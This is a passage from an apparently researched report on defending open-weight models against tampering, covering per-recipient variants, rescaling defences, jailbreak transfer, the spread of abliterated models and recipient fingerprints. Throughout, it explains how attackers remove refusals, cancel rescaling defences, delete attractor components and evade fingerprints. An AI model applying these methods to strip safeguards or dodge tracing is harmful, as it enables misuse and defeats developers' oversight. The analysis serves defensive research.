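|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | None | 125 | 68.9% | 60.0% |
| Filtered | None | 150 | 58.5% | 45.3% |
| Filtered | To speed up training | 125 | 69.3% | 54.0% |
| Unfiltered | To slow down training | 225 | 61.5% | 42.7% |

Without rescaling, the filtered model appears more resistant. After rescaling to slow training, the unfiltered model learns more slowly than the filtered one and does slightly worse on new questions, even though it has seen all the dangerous material. Someone who measured only learning speed would conclude that the unfiltered model was safer.

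Rosati, Carbo and colleagues conclude that a guarantee of resistance based only on a model's knowledge or outputs applies equally to every rescaled version of the model. Such a guarantee cannot ensure more resistance than the fastest-learning version has. They also give an example of a model that has no knowledge of a task but can learn it in one step. The model computes ax, with a = 0, and the right answer is x, where x is either 1 or −1. With half the squared error as the loss, the gradient is −1, so one step of size 1 changes a to 1 and makes every answer correct.

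Their claim that filtering may provide little or no resistance is stronger than their data support. The sped-up filtered model caught up on the training questions, but its accuracy on new questions was still six points below that of the unfiltered model. They did not speed up the unfiltered model in the same way, so the gap between the fastest versions of the two could be larger. They used plain gradient descent with one step size, three runs per version and at most 293 steps. *Deep Ignorance* ran its attacks for up to 10,000 steps on scientific text, and nobody has repeated those longer attacks on rescaled models.

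The finding does show that function-preserving changes can considerably alter the speed of an attack. In another experiment, rescaling a very small language model cut the number of steps needed to restore unlearned knowledge from 280 to 25. This was a single comparison, and the original and rescaled models both learned fastest at the largest of the three step sizes tried, so a larger one might have narrowed the gap.

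### Retuning the recipe for each copy

If rescaling can slow an attack, a developer could rescale each recipient's copy by different factors. A recipe with fixed settings might then work on Anna's copy but make almost no progress on Ben's. Whether this helps depends on how easily Ben can adjust the settings.

In the simplest case, an attacker can cancel the defence by changing only the training step size. Rosati, Carbo and colleagues attached a small trainable layer to a frozen language model and multiplied the layer's input by a factor s. At s = 1, the layer typically learned to classify news articles after a single step. At s = 0.02, it took about 306 steps, and at 0.015 or less it failed to reach the target within 500. But they showed that dividing the step size by s² restores the original course of training exactly. An attacker who didn't know s could try a few step sizes.

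A full model with different factors in every head would be harder to adjust, because no single step size suits all the weights. *TamperBench* uses 40 trials per attack, which gives a rough idea of what an automatic search would cost. If each trial cost as much as the $20 replay in the cost model, adapting the recipe to a new copy would cost $800, and the average cost per user would rise from $22 to about $820. With five trials, the average would be about $122. Either figure might deter casual users, but both are far below the $20,000 cost of a fresh break.

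Attackers could avoid most of this effort by standardizing the scales first. In each head, a program could rescale the query and key weights so that both sets have the same overall size. The result would be the same whatever factor the developer had used, so settings found on one standardized copy would work on all the others. This is an inference from the formulas. Rosati, Carbo and colleagues note that rescaling a copy takes a single pass over these weights and needs no training or data, and standardizing should take no more. In the cost model, *a* would then be close to zero.

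Rosati, Zeng and colleagues designed a stronger function-preserving defence called SpecDef. It greatly increases how much selected weight matrices stretch certain vectors, then inserts extra layers that cancel the effect, so the outputs stay the same. But the loss becomes so sensitive to small changes in the weights that training needs tiny steps. With enough stretching, these steps are too small to have any effect at the computer's numerical precision. Applying SpecDef to ten layers of OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b took less than 15 seconds, so a developer could feasibly vary it for each recipient.

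However, Rosati, Zeng and colleagues also prove that an attacker who knows enough about SpecDef, or about a broad class of similar defences, can make training fast again. Doing so enlarges the model in proportion to the number of weights affected. They recommend such defences mainly against accidental misuse, and conclude that stopping determined attackers will require more than slowing training. Choosing different layers for each recipient probably wouldn't change this, since a program can measure how much each matrix stretches vectors and find the unusual ones.

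Direction removal has no step size, so rescaling that only slows training doesn't protect against it. A developer would have to change what the user measures, such as how the model represents refusals internally, and that requires variants that differ in more than the arrangement and scale of their weights.

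## Variants trained or rewritten to behave differently under attack

A variant hinders a tampering recipe only if it responds to the recipe differently from the copies attackers used to develop it. Moving the refusal direction isn't enough, because each user of the recipe measures that direction on their own copy.

The developer could vary the design instead. Refusals might depend on one direction in Anna's copy and on five in Ben's, so a recipe for removing a single direction would work on Anna's copy but not on Ben's. But attackers who know both designs can write a recipe that removes up to five directions and use it on every copy. The protection depends on how many designs the developer has, which may be far fewer than the number of variants, and on how much work each new design adds for attackers (*a* in the cost model).

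No published study appears to have measured *a* for variants of a language model. The closest experiments used image classifiers and tested whether a misleading image made with one version also fooled another.

### A different classifier for each buyer

Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2021), in *Mitigating Adversarial Attacks by Distributing Different Copies to Different Buyers*, considered a company that sells an image classifier to many buyers, one of whom wants to attack another. In their example, the classifier reads road signs for self-driving cars. The attacker tries slightly altered signs on their own car until it misreads one (an adversarial input), then puts that sign where the victim will drive past. If both cars have the same classifier, a sign that fools one also fools the other.

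A seller can give each buyer a different copy of a classifier by rewriting it with a secret random number, without further training. One method, the attractor rewriter, adds a component that compares the image with secret patterns for each class and adds the results to the classifier's scores. This hardly affects ordinary images but creates many steep bumps and holes in the scores. An attacker looks for small changes to the image that alter the scores quickly, so the search tends to end at a nearby bump. Other copies have their bumps elsewhere, so the altered image usually doesn't fool them.

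The permutation rewriter assigns each class a random partner and adds a fraction of the partner's score to the class's own. Suppose the fraction is 0.8 and a photo scores 1 for "cat" and 0 for everything else. Afterwards, "cat" still scores 1 and the class whose partner is "cat" scores 0.8, so the model still answers "cat". To change that answer, an attacker has to shift the scores of both "cat" and its partner, and the partner differs between copies. With ten classes, there are about 3.6 million ways to assign partners.

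Zhang, Xu and colleagues assumed that buyers could submit images and see the resulting labels, but could not see the classifier's parameters, which the seller would keep on a server or in tamper-proof hardware. They tried three attacks that need only the labels, and measured how many of the images that fooled one copy also fooled another. The table shows the results for GTSRB, a set of images of German traffic signs in 43 classes. For the attractor rewriter, it gives results for the better of two designs.

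| How the copies differ | Boundary attack | HopSkipJump | GeoDA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained independently | 5.4% | 7.0% | 7.8% |
| Permutation rewriter | 7.9% | 19.8% | 12.1% |
| Attractor rewriter | 0.7% | 0.5% | 8.4% |
| Trained independently, then attractor rewriter | 0.7% | 0.1% | 2.3% |

The attractor rewriter reduced the rate for HopSkipJump to 0.5%, compared with 7.0% for independently trained copies (6.5% in the paper's abstract). It did slightly worse than independent training against GeoDA, and the permutation rewriter did worse against all three attacks.

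The rewriters' main advantage was that they needed little computation and storage. Training another copy took about 3,800 seconds, while the attractor rewriter needed no training and added only 2 kilobytes of storage per copy. It added 0.4 milliseconds to the classifier's 3.5 milliseconds per image and reduced accuracy on ordinary traffic signs from 95.8% to 95.3%.

### Buyers who pool their copies

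A buyer who obtains several copies can average their outputs and search for an image that fools the average. The attractors are in different places in each copy, so they partly cancel out, while the original classifier's weaknesses remain. Zhang, Xu and colleagues found that the attractors' influence declined steadily as the number of pooled copies grew. They assumed a strong attacker who had reconstructed the copies' parameters.

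Three of the same researchers, Zhang, Fang and Chang (2023), later tried to stop this decline in *Adaptive Attractors*. They noted that pooling enough copies would eventually defeat the original design completely. In their new version, the strength of the attractors depends on the image and is greatest when the classifier is either very sure or very unsure of its answer. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photos in ten classes, the success rate of the pooling attack levelled off at about 15%, even with forty copies. They also adapted the boundary attack to several copies, but it could handle no more than ten, so they couldn't tell whether its success rate would level off too.

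Recipients of open-weight models can average the weights as well as the outputs. *Efficient, Robust, and Anti-Collusion Fingerprinting of Image Diffusion Models* (2026) describes this as an attack on fingerprints in image generators. Averaging might also dilute differences that a developer introduced to hinder tampering, depending on how the variants were made.

### Versions that replace one another

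In the buyer experiments, the attacker normally can't see any copy's weights. In *Towards Scalable and Robust Model Versioning*, Ding, Bhagoji and colleagues (2024) gave the attacker the weights of every version of a model except the current one. They considered a company that runs a classifier on its own server and replaces it with a new version whenever someone steals it.

To make the versions differ, Ding and colleagues added artificial images to the training data. They chose a point in the classifier's internal representation far from the ordinary examples and generated images that the classifier would place near it. They labelled these images as the class they wanted to protect, then trained a new classifier from scratch on the combined data. Repeating the process with a different point produces a version with different weaknesses.

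Two versions of a very simple two-class classifier can provably be made completely immune to each other's adversarial inputs. For four versions, the construction used in the proof guarantees only that no more than 17% of possible attacks carry over, and this limit rises as more versions are added.

Researchers trained 50 candidate neural networks and picked a sequence of eight, each time choosing the candidate that best resisted attacks based on its predecessors. On CIFAR-10, attacks made with a single earlier version succeeded against another version 19% of the time on average. Attacks that combined all seven predecessors succeeded against the eighth version 75.2% of the time. A filter that recognized inputs made with earlier versions reduced that rate to 22.5%, but users who run an open-weight model themselves could leave out the filter.

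The company has to replace its classifier only after a theft, so eight versions might last for years. A developer of open-weight models would need a variant for every recipient from the start, and judging by the 75.2% figure, the differences between variants seem to become small after only a few.

### Vision-language models that differ slightly

In *Failures to Find Transferable Image Jailbreaks Between Vision-Language Models*, Schaeffer, Valentine and colleagues (2024) studied more than 40 models that take text and an image as input and answer in text. They searched for images that would make a model answer harmful requests, and tested whether an image made for one model worked on others.

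An image optimized to make one model give harmful answers mostly did not work on other models, even if they shared the same language component. The exceptions were closely related models. In one test, four models started from identical weights and differed only in whether they received additional training data. Their answers were scored on how harmful and useful they were. An image optimized on one model raised that model's score to about 87.5%, and raised the scores of the other three from about 15% to between 40% and 60%.

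Schaeffer and colleagues optimized one image against eight closely related models at once, and it worked almost as well as possible on a ninth, unless the ninth was a model trained in two stages instead of one. No image made for the one-stage models worked on that model, including the image made for all eight. This is encouraging for individualization because it shows that a modest change in training can block an attack, even on a model that started from the same weights. But one exception doesn't show how many such changes a developer could find.

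Text attacks seem to transfer between models more easily. According to the survey *SoK* (2026), the most transferable attack succeeded about 43% of the time on average when the attacker prepared the prompts on one language model and used them on another. Separately trained models evidently share many weaknesses.

### Why these results do not carry over to tampering

In all these experiments, the attacker doesn't have the weights of the model under attack, whereas someone who tampers with an open-weight model works on their own copy.

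| Setting | Target | What the attacker knows about the target | What has to work on another copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buyer against buyer | Another buyer's copy | How the seller makes copies, but not the secret number | An altered image |
| Model versioning | The company's current version | The weights of earlier versions | An altered image |
| Tampering | The attacker's own copy | All its weights | A procedure |

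Like a weight patch, an adversarial image is the result of a search on one particular copy, and the search procedure resembles a tampering recipe. The procedure worked on nearly all copies. With the original attractors in place, HopSkipJump still succeeded on the attacker's own copy for 96.4% of the traffic signs. Schaeffer and colleagues attacked 30 models individually and succeeded every time, in fewer than 500 steps, whether or not the language component had been safety-trained. The low replication rates are therefore weak evidence about whether a tampering recipe would work on other copies.

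Adaptive attractors made attacks on the attacker's own copy harder, reducing HopSkipJump's success rate on traffic signs to 40.2%, but the attacker could see only the labels. An attacker with the weights could find the component that adds the attractors and delete it. The permutation rewriter would be no harder to remove, since anyone who knows the partners can calculate the original scores, apart from a common factor that doesn't affect the answer. Nobody designed these rewriters for people who hold the weights.

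A malicious buyer also gets only one or a few chances to show an altered sign to the victim's car, while Ben can run a recipe on his own copy as often as he likes.

### A direct test

An experiment on language models would have to measure how much work an attack recipe saves on copies its author has never seen. A developer could make 50 variants of one model, all about equally good at ordinary tasks. An independent team would get 20 of them and a description of how the developer made them, then develop the best recipe it could. The researchers would then try the recipe on the other 30.

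They would need to attack each of these variants at least three times: once with the settings unchanged, once with an automatic search for better settings, and once with the team free to rewrite the recipe. A variant that withstands only the first attempt would stop only users who copy instructions without adapting them. The third attempt would show whether *a* is close to F, the cost of the original break.

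TamperBench could supply the attacks and the measure of success, including its limit on how much general knowledge a model can lose. Hossain and colleagues set this limit because some heavily damaged models comply with harmful requests but may be unable to give useful help. The researchers would also record computing time and hours of expert work, to distinguish a recipe that works overnight from one that needs a month of adjustment.

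The comparison groups matter as much as the variants. Identical copies would show the recipe's drawbacks when the copies don't differ, and reordered copies should give the same result if the earlier derivations are right. In a third group, every copy would be the most resistant variant. If this protects the group as well as individual variants would, the benefit comes from hardening the model, not from making the copies different.

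The researchers should also repeat the test with different numbers of variants shown to the team, for example one, two, eight and 20. If success on the unseen variants rises quickly with this number, a few cooperating recipients could develop a recipe that works on everybody's variant. Thirty unseen variants are enough to expose a weak scheme. A recipe that works on 90% of all variants would succeed on all 30 only 4% of the time, so success on all 30 would be strong evidence that most other variants are vulnerable.

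### The cost of training and testing each variant

Variants that behave differently under attack take more work to produce than reordered ones because the developer has to train them, test them or both. Ding and colleagues needed 4.6 hours on one graphics processor for one pass through about 9,000 skin images with all 50 candidates, compared with about three minutes for one ordinary model. They lacked the computing power to test their method on large image datasets.

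Training a leading language model from scratch for even ten recipients would cost billions of dollars. A more realistic option is to train the model once and repeat only the safety training, with different data or methods for each variant. As an illustration, suppose this costs $2,000 per variant.

The developer would also have to check that the safeguards work in each variant. Running all nine TamperBench attacks with 40 settings each takes 360 runs. At $20 per run, the cost model's figure for a replay, testing would cost $7,200 per variant, not counting tests of the model's ordinary abilities. For 10,000 recipients, training and testing would together cost $92 million.

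A developer could reduce the cost to $920,000 by making only 100 variants and giving each to 100 people. But people with the same variant can share settings and patches. Even if nothing carried over between variants, attackers would need only 100 fresh breaks and 10,000 replays, for a total of $2.2 million. That is $220 per user, far below the $20,000 expected with full individualization.

The other way to save on testing is to test only a sample of the variants. Unlike reordered copies, though, separately trained variants may have different flaws. If one variant in a thousand has unusually weak safeguards, a test of 100 variants has about a 90% chance of including none of the weak ones, and about ten of the 10,000 recipients would get a weak copy. Individualization can therefore make the first break easier than it would be with one thoroughly tested model, because attackers who compare their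 copies can start with the weakest.

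## Sharing the tampered model instead of the method

All the schemes described so far try to make a second copy harder to attack. But if Anna uploads her tampered model, Ben can run it instead of attacking his own variant.

### The darknet argument

Biddle and colleagues, who worked at Microsoft, made this argument about music, films and software in 2002. They used the word "darknet" for all the networks through which people share copies, and started from three assumptions:

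1. Some users will have any widely distributed work in a form that they can copy.
2. Users will copy it if they can and if it interests them.
3. Fast connections link the users.

The first assumption allows for copy protection. A few users, perhaps experts, will defeat it, and everyone else can get the work from them.

Biddle and colleagues called a protection system strong if knowledge gained from breaking one copy is useless for breaking others, which is the goal of individualization. They concluded that even sophisticated protection would be ineffective if the darknet instantly delivered every work to everyone who wanted it. If people shared only within small, isolated groups, even weak protection would work well, because a break would stay in the group where it began. The value of individualization therefore depends on how easily people can share tampered models.

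### Whether somebody publishes a tampered version

Anyone who receives an open-weight model can copy it, so the first assumption depends on whether somebody will remove the safeguards and publish the result. *Is Abliteration Getting Harder?* (2026), a study of refusal removal, covered ten base models. Other people had already published versions of nine of them without refusals, and the researchers then published five such versions of the tenth, OLMo-2-32B. The sample is small, and the researchers did not test how well the existing versions worked for four of the nine models.

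Larger counts come from searches of Hugging Face, but they measure slightly different things. *Consiglieres in the Shadow* (Lin, Li and colleagues, 2025) started from known uncensored models and datasets and used a neural network to find related ones. *Uncensored AI in the Wild* (Sokhansanj, 2025) searched for keywords such as "uncensored" and "abliterated". 10a Labs also used keywords and had an AI model sort the results.

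| Count | Data up to | Repositories | Reason for caution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lin and colleagues | March 2025 | 11,598 | Includes models that never had safeguards |
| Sokhansanj | September 2025 | 8,608 | Keywords included "roleplay", which need not involve tampering |
| 10a Labs | March 2026 | 12,182 | Nobody checked the AI model's labels |

In each count, many of the repositories are compressed copies of other people's models. More recent figures cover only models with particular labels. NPR's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* reported in May 2026 that Hugging Face listed over 6,000 abliterated models, up from about 600 in 2024. Stokel-Walker's *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* (2026) gives a figure of more than 6,500 for July, including models tagged as uncensored or as products of Heretic, the tool that made it possible to remove refusals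 with a single command.

Heretic sped up production. 10a Labs counted about 89 new original models a month in the 22 months before its release and about 338 a month afterwards. One account used it on 72 families of base models in 79 days. Sokhansanj found that growth tended to jump after major open-weight releases, which suggests that people adapt new models quickly. Neither study measured the time between a model's release and its first tampered version. According to NPR, Heretic can finish in a few minutes, so the delay could be very short.

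### Who makes and distributes them

10a Labs found at least 1,055 accounts that had published original uncensored models, and 61% of these accounts had published only one. A largely separate group of at least 1,011 accounts repackages other people's models. Three of these accounts made 52% of the compressed copies. The largest, mradermacher, takes public requests and had about 3,000 discussions on its request page.

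Anna wouldn't have to make her tampered model convenient to use, because other people could do that for her. For example, an account called huihui-ai published 192 originals, and other people turned them into about 1,800 compressed versions without any visible coordination.

Some of the work is commercial. Venice.ai, a company that sells access to AI models, commissioned an uncensored version of a Mistral model from a well-known hobbyist. The same volunteers who repackage amateur models then made many of its 73 further copies.

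### Downloads and harmful use

The models that Sokhansanj tracked had about 43.1 million downloads in total, compared with 38.4 million for the popular unmodified model Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct alone. Downloads overstate the number of users, because someone who runs a model on a rented computer may download it again each time. Hugging Face does not publish figures per user. But the total also leaves out downloads from other sites and from the 837 repositories without data.

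Lin and colleagues report an average of 15,461 downloads per model, but the ten most popular models account for almost half of the total. One of these, Mistral-7B-v0.1, has about 20 million downloads. It was released without safeguards, so its downloads do not measure demand for tampered models.

People who download a tampered model get one that is more likely to comply with unsafe requests. Sokhansanj sent 50 unsafe requests to each of 20 modified models and five unmodified ones. The modified models complied with 80.0% on average, and the unmodified ones with 19.2%. These figures measure how often the models complied, and a compliant answer can still be wrong.

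It is much harder to find out what users do with the models, because they run them on their own computers, where neither the developer nor the host can see the requests. NPR describes the evidence of harmful use as anecdotal. Its examples include a member of a pro-ISIS chat room who claimed to have researched explosives with an uncensored model. The models also have legitimate uses, such as security research and simulating attacks for police training.

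On GitHub, a site for sharing code, 10a Labs identified 1,643 projects that use or recommend uncensored models and classified 25% of them as explicitly malicious. The rest could serve harmless or harmful purposes. Lin and colleagues found 32 listings related to uncensored models on three underground forums. Both findings show that some people build harmful tools on these models, but they don't measure how many victims the tools have.

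The best-established harm from sharing tampered models is AI-generated child sexual abuse material. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) says that modified open-weight image models have become the most common tools for making it.

### File size and hardware

When Biddle and colleagues wrote, most people still had 56-kilobit modems, and a four-megabyte song took almost ten minutes to download. Films were so large that only very determined users would get them from the darknet. The most common repository in Sokhansanj's data is 15.8 gigabytes, which takes about 21 minutes to download at 100 megabits per second. A 4-bit version of around 4 gigabytes takes little more than five minutes. The third assumption therefore holds for models of this size.

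Quantized versions made up 47.5% of the repositories that Sokhansanj counted, but only about 10% of the downloads. The download share probably understates their use, since many people get them through Ollama, a program with its own model library. The GitHub projects mention Ollama three times as often as direct downloads from Hugging Face.

Size is more of an obstacle for the largest models. A model with 405 billion weights needs about 200 gigabytes even in 4-bit form, so it would take four and a half hours to download, and few home computers have enough memory to run it. Dombrowski and colleagues found that tampering increased estimated dangerous capability more in larger models. They calculated this estimate by multiplying a model's score on a test of hazardous knowledge by how often it complied with dangerous requests. The tampered models that spread most easily are therefore likely to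 be among the less dangerous ones.

Hosted services let customers use a tampered model without downloading anything or owning suitable hardware. SC Media's *Abliteration.ai launches service for uncensored AI models* describes a company that offers a modified version of GLM-5.3, a large Chinese model, through a web browser. But a company that runs such a service is easier to find than a private user, and can be sued or regulated.

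### Hosting rules and takedowns

In the late 1990s, people shared music from central servers, often at universities or companies. Copyright holders sent legal threats, and these servers soon fell out of mainstream use. Napster left the songs on users' computers but kept a central index, which courts ordered it to police. Its successor Gnutella had no central index, but a tiny fraction of users supplied most of the files, and lawyers could find those users through their network addresses.

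Most tampered models are still shared much as in the first stage, as files on one company's servers under the uploader's account name. This makes takedowns possible, but Hugging Face has made limited use of them. According to Lin and colleagues, Hugging Face acts only when users report a model, and had flagged 16.5% of the models they found. Stokel-Walker reports that the company removed one model marketed for cyberattacks and left many others online.

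A determined effort would probably achieve more, because a few accounts do most of the repackaging. 10a Labs calls them the narrowest point in the supply. However, copies would remain elsewhere. Lin and colleagues found 33% of the models they studied on at least one of five other platforms. The models of Triangle104, a large repackager, have disappeared from Hugging Face, but 10a Labs says copies persist.

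Users may respond to a wider ban by moving the models to another site, as they did with image models. Under pressure from payment processors, the sharing site Civitai announced that it would ban models that imitate real people. 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People* describes how users organized to download the models and upload them to Hugging Face. Heretic's developer told NPR that he is already working to keep his tool available in case platforms remove abliterated models.

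People would turn next to peer-to-peer networks, as they did in 2023 to share the leaked weights of Meta's first LLaMA model. Biddle and colleagues expected that if these networks also came under pressure, people would go back to sharing among friends, and a few enthusiasts who belong to several groups would carry popular works from one group to the next.

Takedowns could still reduce use of the models without eliminating them. Between mid-2024 and late 2025, the number of new GitHub projects using uncensored models rose from about 30 a month to between 140 and 188. The rise began before Heretic existed, when Ollama was making such models easier to install. If convenience attracts users, making the models harder to get should deter some of them, though probably not those with a serious purpose.

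### Trusting a stranger's model

Ben also has to trust whoever uploaded the model, as users of cracked games do. Weight files are less likely to carry malware if they use safetensors, a now-common format that Sokhansanj describes as more secure than older ones. But Ben can't easily tell whether the uploader has damaged the model or trained it to give bad advice.

Reputation seems to solve part of the problem. Five accounts served 60.6% of the downloads that Sokhansanj tracked, and twenty served 85.8%. Users may choose these accounts because they trust them, or because they offer the most models. A first-time anonymous leaker has no such reputation, but could let an established repackager pass the model on.

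### Smaller groups of recipients

Biddle and colleagues limited their argument to works that reach thousands or millions of practically anonymous users, and excluded military and industrial secrets. Their argument might therefore not apply if a developer gave a model to fewer people.

Suppose each of N recipients independently has a probability p of publishing a tampered version. The chance that at least one does so is

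1 − (1 − p)^N

The table uses an illustrative value of p = 1/1,000 and shows what would happen if tracing deterred most people who would otherwise publish.

| Recipients | No tracing | Tracing deters 90% | Tracing deters 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 2% | 0.2% | 0.02% |
| 1,000 | 63% | 10% | 1% |
| 10,000 | Over 99.9% | 63% | 10% |

Publication is unlikely with 20 recipients even without tracing, but almost certain with 10,000 unless tracing deters nearly everyone. Real recipients are not independent or equally likely to publish, and nobody has measured p for AI models. Biddle and colleagues expected companies to stay mostly within the law and police their own networks, which suggests a low p for business customers.

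Experts may behave differently from companies. The researchers who published the missing versions of OLMo-2-32B restricted access only by requiring users to request it, and they approved every request automatically.

### Attackers with special requirements

A criminal group might want a model for a particular task and have no use for the models hobbyists publish. It might also tamper with a model itself and not share it on the darknet. Lin and colleagues found some demand for specialized models, including 413 whose descriptions mention offensive cybersecurity.

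However, such a group can start from a tampered model that somebody else has published. Lin and colleagues counted 744 models that people had made by merging uncensored models with each other or with ordinary ones. Often the group does not need to change the weights any further. 10a Labs describes a GitHub user who built two hacking tools, one of them a malware generator, on a published uncensored model by adding instructions, an interface and connections to other software. A group that still chooses to break its own variant has to break only that one, as in the earlier cost model.

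### Whether tracing deters publication

Biddle and colleagues thought people would feel uneasy about sharing a file that might contain their identity. A leaker who tries to remove a fingerprint also can't be sure it is gone, because only the publisher knows how to look for it. But at the time, no court had accepted a media fingerprint as evidence of a crime. Biddle and colleagues expected getting one accepted to be difficult, because detection produces some false positives and the accused has plenty of room for denial. They also saw no reasonable legal response if everyone shared files despite the marks.

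Identification deters people only if they have something to lose. Many people who publish tampered models now make little effort to hide. Heretic's author speaks to reporters under his own name, and Venice.ai advertises its uncensored models. Most of these publishers currently face no penalty, so their openness doesn't show that they would ignore tracing.

Google's terms for its Gemma models forbid attempts to circumvent the safety filters. *Is Abliteration Getting Harder?* was published without its modified versions of Gemma-2-27B because the researchers could not say that the terms allowed their release. Other people had already put such versions on Hugging Face. In this case, the terms restrained researchers with a reputation to protect but did not keep modified models from the public.

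Legal pressure has had some effect elsewhere. Legal action against people who shared large music collections appeared successful to Biddle and colleagues, and Denuvo's lawsuit may have led one group of crackers to stop. In both cases, people could see others facing legal action. A developer of individualized models would probably have to trace and sue somebody before the fingerprints deterred anyone else.

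### Stolen and false identities

Tracing can also point to the wrong person. If Carl steals Anna's password, downloads her variant, removes the safeguards and publishes the result, the fingerprint leads to Anna. If he registers under an invented name instead, it leads to nobody. Even a perfect identity check at registration would not help if he copied the file from Anna's computer.

The developer can still close Anna's account and refuse to send her further models. Investigators might find Carl through payments or network addresses, but the fingerprint only gives them a starting point. Anna may have to prove that she didn't leak the model. Every such case also weakens the fingerprint as evidence, because a recipient who did leak a model can claim that somebody stole it.

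This limits deterrence, however heavy the penalty. In the example with 10,000 recipients, about ten would publish a tampered model if copies weren't traced. If one in ten of them uses a stolen or false identity, tracing can deter at most the other nine, and the chance of publication stays at 63% or more. The people most willing to go to this trouble probably have the most to gain from the model or the most to fear from being found.

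Everyone who downloads Carl's version gets a copy with Anna's fingerprint, and the developer has no record of these downloaders. Sokhansanj notes that third parties who host a model don't necessarily require the login that the original developer requires.

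## Fingerprints that identify the recipient of a copy

To trace a tampered model to Anna, the developer needs a mark that only her copy had and that is still readable after the tampering. Most research on marking language models aims only to help companies prove that a model is theirs, for example when somebody offers it online in breach of the licence. One mark shared by all copies is enough for that.

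### What different marks can establish

Researchers use the word "fingerprint" for several kinds of evidence, most of which can't distinguish Anna's copy from Ben's.

An ownership mark shows who made the model and is the same in every copy. A lineage trait is a property that a model has without anyone adding it and that models derived from it tend to inherit. For example, *Fingerprinting LLMs via Prompt Injection* (2025) describes a search for prompts that ask for a random word but end in a suffix that makes a particular base model prefer a certain word. The survey *Implicit Identity Technologies for LLMs* (2026) lists other traits, such as characteristic ways of reasoning through a logic problem. These traits are also the same in every copy of the model.

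A watermark is a hidden signal in the text a model writes. It helps a verifier establish where a text came from, using only the text itself. Watermarks trained into open-weight models are not yet ready for use because they make the text worse and often don't survive ordinary fine-tuning, according to *LLM Fingerprinting via Semantically Conditioned Watermarks* (Gloaguen, Staab and colleagues, 2025).

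| Mark | What it can establish | What the verifier needs |
|---|---|---|
| Recipient's fingerprint | Whose copy this was | Answers to chosen queries, or the weights |
| Ownership mark | Who made the model | Answers to chosen queries, or the weights |
| Lineage trait | Which model this one descends from | Answers to chosen queries, or the weights |
| Output watermark | Which model wrote a text | The text |

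The studies mostly assume that the suspect hosts the model on a server and the verifier can only send it queries. If someone instead uploads a tampered model to Hugging Face, the developer can download it, examine the weights and run it in private.

### How much information a fingerprint must hold

A fingerprint must hold at least log₂ N bits, rounded up, to identify one of N recipients. That is 14 bits for 10,000 recipients and 22 bits for three million.

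The developer could choose 14 secret questions and train each copy to give one of two unusual answers to each question, one standing for 0 and the other for 1. Anna's copy would then have a different pattern of answers from Ben's.

Fourteen questions are enough only if every answer is correct. If each bit has a 10% chance of being wrong, the developer reads all 14 correctly only 23% of the time. Because 10,000 of the 16,384 possible patterns are in use, a pattern with one wrong bit has about a 61% chance of matching another recipient. If the developer asks five questions per bit and takes the majority answer, it needs 70 questions but reads the whole pattern correctly 89% of the time. Error-correcting codes achieve the same with fewer questions.

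### Secret questions and answers

Fine-tuning can teach a model to give a fixed answer to a secret question. The difficulty is choosing the pairs. A question made of random words hardly affects the model's other behaviour, but it is easy to recognize and block. A natural question with a random answer is harder to notice, but learning many such pairs damages the model. Nasery, Hayase and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Fingerprinting of Large Language Models*, found a compromise they call Perinucleus sampling, in which the answer is unusual but still makes sense:

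1. A language model writes the beginning of a sentence, such as "The best pet for a small flat is a".
2. The developer calculates how likely the model is to continue with each possible word. Suppose "cat" has a probability of 55%, "dog" 27%, "fish" 5%, "hamster" 4% and "rabbit" 3%.
3. The developer sets aside the most likely words that together reach 80%, here "cat" and "dog", and picks one of the next three at random, for example "hamster".
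4. The developer fine-tunes the model until "hamster" is its first choice. To limit the damage, the developer averages the weights with the original ones after every step and mixes in ordinary text from the original model.

Nasery, Hayase and colleagues put 24,576 pairs into Llama-3.1-8B without a significant drop in its benchmark scores. When the pairs were natural questions with random answers, the scores fell markedly after 256 pairs. To identify recipients, the developer would give each copy a different selection of pairs.

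The verifier needs only query access to ask the questions and check the answers. A host can interfere by adding its own instructions to every request. This reduced the share of correct answers from 99% to 55%, but training with such instructions brought it back to 98.5%. A related method, Chain & Hash, also withstood added instructions. In *Hey, That's My Model! Introducing Chain & Hash, An LLM Fingerprinting Technique*, Russinovich and Salem (2024) report tests on two models marked using adapters. One attempt was enough in 27 of 28 cases, and the remaining case took two.

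### A signal spread over many answers

Gloaguen and colleagues replaced memorized answers with a weak statistical signal that appears only when the model writes about one topic or, in their main tests, in French.

The signal depends on a secret key. At each point in a text, the key and the preceding tokens divide the vocabulary into green and red tokens. The developer keeps a frozen copy of the model as a teacher and raises the probability it assigns to green tokens. The model then learns to imitate this altered teacher on French text and the unaltered teacher on all other text.

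To check a suspect model, the verifier asks 1,000 questions in French, joins the answers together and counts the green tokens. If γ is the share of green tokens expected by chance, g the share observed and n the number of tokens, the test statistic is roughly

Z = (g − γ) / √(γ(1 − γ)/n)

Suppose γ is 50% and the model produces 55% green tokens. For one 200-token answer, Z is 1.4, which could easily be chance. For 1,000 such answers, Z is about 45. If fine-tuning lowered the green share to 52%, Z would still be about 18. Gloaguen and colleagues put the cost of the queries at about 20 cents.

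Their method left three models' average benchmark scores unchanged or lowered them by one percentage point. The largest single drop was in the smallest model's programming score, from 37% to 31%.

The tests covered one owner's mark rather than separate marks for thousands of recipients. A developer could presumably give each recipient a different key. One set of answers would then be enough to test all the keys, but each key would require its own training run.

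### Marks in the weights

With access to the weights, the verifier can look for a mark that has no visible effect on the answers. A simple scheme shows how this can work. The developer generates a secret pattern u for Anna, a list with +1 or −1 for each of n weights, and adds a small multiple of it, εu, to the original weights W. If Anna changes her copy by τ and publishes it, the weights are

W′ = W + εu + τ

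The developer subtracts the original weights and calculates how closely the difference follows Anna's pattern:

(W′ − W)·u / n = ε + τ·u / n

If Anna's changes are unrelated to the pattern, their contributions are positive about as often as negative and mostly cancel. If the mark covers a million weights and Anna's changes are typically ten times as large as ε, the last term is only about 1% of ε. Ben's pattern gives a score close to zero, so the developer can tell it from Anna's. Rounding errors from quantization should mostly cancel in the same way.

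These figures come from the formula, not from an experiment. The scheme also requires the weights to be in their original positions. Anna could reorder the neurons, but the developer could undo this by using weight matching against the original model. If Anna instead trained an unmarked model to imitate her copy, the new model would not contain the pattern.

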